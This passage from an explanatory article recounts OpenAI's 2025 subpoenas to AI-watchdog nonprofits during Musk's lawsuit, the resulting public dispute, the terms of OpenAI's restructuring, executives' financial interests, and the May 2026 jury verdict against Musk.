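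The judge then wrote that the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". By 29 August he had blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

The ruling did not cancel The Midas Project's subpoena. It settled a dispute about the bid and Meta, while most of what OpenAI wanted from Johnston concerned other things. It would have made the demands about Meta and about for-profit investment in OpenAI harder to enforce, since these overlapped with the bid. For the remaining demands, it only indicated the court's attitude. The ruling also postponed the discovery rather than barring it permanently.

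The reported dispute was about the bid, but critics have sometimes overstated the ruling. thezvi, for example, wrote as if the judge had admonished OpenAI for its demands on Encode. Still, the judge objected to the scope of what OpenAI was seeking, which was also the main problem with Johnston's subpoena. The timing also helped, because the ruling came a few days before Johnston's objections would have been due.

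### How Johnston responded

Johnston found a lawyer and talked to other nonprofits that had received subpoenas. He learned that lawyers considered the requests "unreasonable" and that he did not have to produce everything. When Field's article appeared on 20 October, Johnston had avoided handing over all the documents. Field did not report whether he had handed over some of them or sent a formal written objection.

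There is no report that OpenAI ever asked a court to enforce either subpoena. In October Kwon wrote on X, in a post about Encode, that discovery was closed, and a motion to compel would normally be too late after that. OpenAI had been more persistent with Meta, taking it to court within about a month of its objection. Perhaps OpenAI thought Meta's documents would be more useful, or expected to lose after the August ruling. Kwon said the requests were broad because asking for "all" documents is standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. That is often true, but negotiating is much easier for a company with a legal department than for a group with one employee.

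### The other nonprofits

Field named six other organisations that had said they received subpoenas:

- Encode received one in early August, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the restructuring.
- The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, received one on 2 October. Its president, Max Tegmark, had received one personally in August. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had a firmer reason to ask it about him.
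- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to produce its documents on two California bills as well. One was an AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, and the other might have barred OpenAI's conversion.
- The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants in the Bay Area, got a few questions about Musk, Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a request for everything it had on OpenAI's structure. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, called this "clearly a fishing expedition" and said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.
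- Ekō, a campaign group, had run a campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission.
- The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had opposed the restructuring. The Decoder reported that OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The homeowners were an elderly couple.

Page pointed out that the recipients he knew of had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, while The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs in Musk's lawsuit. But OpenAI does not seem to have subpoenaed every group that criticised it. The Tech Oversight Project, which published the Files with The Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena by the time of Field's article.

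## The public dispute from October 2025 and what followed in 2026

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, turned the subpoenas into a public controversy with a thread on X on 10 October 2025. The San Francisco Standard had reported on some of them in September, but its story suggested that OpenAI was asking only about links to Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin revealed that OpenAI had also demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators were still debating the bill when the subpoena arrived.

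Calvin had kept quiet until Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. He said he had not wanted the debate to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Then Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin thought this was badly misleading, because OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. He accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

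Johnston posted his own account the same day. His case was harder for OpenAI to explain because The Midas Project, unlike Encode, had not filed a brief in the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin within hours. He wrote that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to file in his support without fully disclosing its funding. He said that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's commercial competitors. Kwon said the subpoena was a routine step, not an accusation, and that a group with no relevant documents could simply reply that it had none.

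Encode had filed an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider advises the court, on whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. There was some basis for wondering who was behind it, since Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, complained in 1997 that allies of one of the parties file the vast majority of such briefs. But Michael Page, the former litigator who worked on the Not for Private Gain letter, wrote that it is highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way. He also pointed out that Encode's brief included information about its funding, which addressed who was behind the brief, though it may not have named every donor to Encode.

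Kwon wondered why a safety group would side with Musk. The reason is that many people in AI safety thought the nonprofit's control over OpenAI was worth protecting, no matter who was suing to protect it. The AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of many critics whose replies thezvi collected, said most people in the field were sceptical of the restructuring.

In a second post, Kwon described The Midas Project as one of several groups, some "suddenly newly formed", that had campaigned in support of Musk's position after Musk sued OpenAI. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

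Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had argued more broadly in the San Francisco Standard's September story, which The Decoder quoted, that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She said the public should know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors. O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026).

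Her argument resembles The Midas Project's own. The group had said that the public should know about the financial interests of OpenAI's directors, and it is fair to ask the same about a watchdog. The main difference is that a charity's directors control its assets and must legally use them for its purpose, while The Midas Project controlled nothing at OpenAI. Anyone could also check the group's claims against the sources it cited. The group had addressed O'Leary's main question two months before the subpoenas by declaring on the Files website that it had taken no money from Musk, xAI or any other competitor. OpenAI did not have to believe the statement, but it would have been a natural place to start.

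OpenAI's suspicions sometimes rested on little evidence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gets conspiracy-brained, sues nonprofits*, OpenAI called Jeffrey Gardner, whose home belonged to a company named Tesla Place, a "prop" used to hide an opponent's true identity.

### Johnston's answers

Johnston replied to Kwon that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He said the group would have told OpenAI this if the company had asked "a single time". Futurism reported that he added that the group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

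Kwon was roughly right about the timing. Nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024, and Musk had first sued on 29 February. But OpenAI did not announce its restructuring plan until December 2024, and the group's first campaign was about Cognition. Both facts make it less likely that the group was set up as a front for Musk's lawsuit.

The group's criticism of xAI also makes secret funding from Musk less likely but doesn't rule it out. Page noted that all the subpoenaed groups he knew of had publicly criticised Musk.

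Asking Johnston might not have settled the matter, because a lawyer preparing for trial has good reason to want an answer that carries legal consequences if false. But OpenAI could have got one with a much shorter subpoena. Encode's experience also suggests that OpenAI did not pursue the funding question very persistently. Calvin said Encode formally replied that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI never responded. Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, in which Encode's counsel denied having some materials and refused to provide others. These accounts are compatible if the exchanges came before Encode's formal reply.

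### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer on the same day as Calvin's thread. In a post that Goldman quoted, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by speaking up, and said these were his personal views. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get OpenAI and had extensive reach, but argued that OpenAI could fight Musk using what was already public and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

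Achiam compared the episode to OpenAI's earlier agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. He wrote that when a former employee exposed the agreements, the company admitted its mistake and corrected it. This time, Kwon defended the subpoenas twice.

Achiam did not claim to know why OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, so his post is better evidence of how they looked to a senior employee than of what the company intended. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and had not supervised them closely. Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. His explanation is plausible for the drafting of the subpoenas but fits less well with Kwon's later response, since Kwon could have blamed the lawyers and instead called the demands routine.

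Most of the public reaction was hostile to OpenAI, and some of it was exaggerated. Gizmodo reported in a headline that OpenAI was suing nonprofits, but OpenAI had only demanded evidence from them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called Lee's phrase "scorched-earth legal tactics" extremely hyperbolic. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that such demands might be appropriate in a fight between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He compared the demands to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

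### How Johnston's account developed

The core of Johnston's account did not change between October 2025 and the 2026 coverage. He said that OpenAI sent someone to his home, demanded far more than information about his links to Musk, and could have learned about those links by asking him. Kwon published the subpoena, which confirmed how much it demanded. No document can confirm that Musk never gave the group money, and that claim still depends mainly on Johnston's word.

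Field's article made clear that Johnston was away when the knock came. His post on X ten days earlier, in which he wrote that he "got a knock at my door in Oklahoma", sounds as if he had answered it.

Johnston at first guessed at OpenAI's motives, writing that perhaps it wanted to find out whom it needed to buy off, or to bury his group in paperwork while the attorneys general were deciding on the restructuring. The Future of Life Institute interviewed him for a podcast on 27 November. The episode's title, *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*, presented a motive as fact. The institute was hardly a neutral host, since it had also received subpoenas.

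Johnston also told Field that he had tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas and that every insurer had turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said, calling this another way of constraining speech. Futurism later attributed the refusals to news coverage of the group's involvement in the lawsuit.

If Johnston's account is right, the subpoenas did lasting harm to a group that had about a year's money in the bank. A watchdog without legal insurance has to be more careful about whom it criticises. But the insurers' refusals are poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Insurers avoid customers who are already involved in a legal dispute, and they might have refused Johnston even if OpenAI had asked him only about Musk. The other insurers' reasons are also unclear.

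Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought the subpoenas were distracting from the restructuring, which she considered the real story.

### The terms of the restructuring

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, eight days after Field's article. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's reached an agreement with the company. These were the main terms:

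- The OpenAI nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. At a valuation of $500 billion, this was worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders.
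- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

The Midas Project had told the IRS that OpenAI was about to drop the safeguards it had reported in its tax returns. The terms kept one safeguard, the charity's control of the business, but only part of another, the priority of the charitable purpose over profit, because directors can weigh the mission against shareholders' returns on matters other than safety and security.

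The foundation has strong control over the company on paper. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, it shares all but one of its directors with the company. It also doesn't have to spend a minimum share of its assets each year, because it counts as a public charity. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of California nonprofits, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

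A 26% stake is far more than the charity's earlier 2% or so of ordinary equity, but the charity also gave up its right to the profits above the caps. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the charity got a fair price, because OpenAI negotiated most of the caps privately with investors. Johnston had hoped that public pressure would improve the terms, but it is hard to know whether it did.

### Altman's equity and Brockman's holdings

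The complaint's most eye-catching charge was that Altman might receive shares worth billions of dollars. He had not received any by October 2026, though OpenAI could still grant him some. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports a Vanity Fair interview in which Altman confirmed that he held no direct equity and had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup fund he once ran. He said he regretted not taking stock, because having none had "weirdly" destroyed trust.

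The trial of Musk's lawsuit revealed much more about the financial interests of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Reuters reported on 4 May 2026 that he had disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion. He also held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

Brockman's stake is worth a huge sum for a co-founder of a charity, but that does not prove an excess benefit, because it may have been worth very little when he received it. His ties to Altman may also have kept him from judging OpenAI's deals with Altman's companies impartially, if he had any say over them.

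James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, cited these disclosures in a letter to Altman on 8 May. Comer wanted to know whether people were using money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which executives had invested. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for all of OpenAI's documents about that committee and the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He set a deadline of 22 May. It is unclear whether OpenAI met it.

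The letter's most specific example was Helion, the fusion company that also appeared in The Midas Project's complaint. Altman had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Comer quoted, Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous valuation. Some OpenAI employees avoided an internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

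The press reports on the complaint had contained no evidence about prices, but Comer's account of the proposal provided some. At a $35 billion valuation, $500 million would buy about 1.4% of Helion. At the earlier valuation, the same share would have cost less than $85 million. Whether the higher price would have been an overpayment depends on how much progress Helion had made since the earlier valuation. The deal Comer described was only proposed and never happened, so it could not have produced an excess benefit.

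Comer relied on news reports and did not mention The Midas Project. His committee can demand documents and propose new laws, but it cannot tax anyone or revoke a charity's exemption.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could provide better evidence. A company doing so in the US must disclose its executives' holdings and any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive or director has a material interest. OpenAI filed its preliminary papers in June 2026, but confidentially, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

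### The verdict

Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026, when a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, which was only advisory. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Musk had filed the federal case in August 2024, so the verdict meant that he knew, or should have known, about the conduct behind the charitable trust claim by August 2021 and the conduct behind the unjust enrichment claim by August 2022.

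The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had misused the charity. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped them, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He was right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI on the merits, but the appeal looks difficult. The jury decided when Musk knew enough to sue, which is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overrule juries on such questions, and the judge said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). There were no reports of a ruling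 on the appeal by early December 2026.

The verdict does not bind the IRS, which has its own time limits and was not part of the case.

### Musk's money and the fate of the complaint

OpenAI justified the subpoenas with the suspicion that Musk funded The Midas Project, but it does not appear to have produced any evidence that he did. In October 2025, after the period for gathering evidence had closed, Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "still" curious about Encode's backers and that most of its questions remained unanswered. In April 2026 he asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)). Musk's donations to the Future of Life Institute are not evidence that he funded Johnston's group. OpenAI never obtained the full records it had demanded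 from Johnston, so the lack of evidence does not settle the question.

There is no publicly known IRS action on the complaint either. Because of the secrecy rules, the public would not know whether the IRS had rejected it or was still investigating. The next public document that could bear on the complaint is OpenAI's Form 990 for 2025, the first to cover the restructuring. With the usual extensions, it was due in mid-November 2026, and OpenAI must give a copy to anyone who asks.
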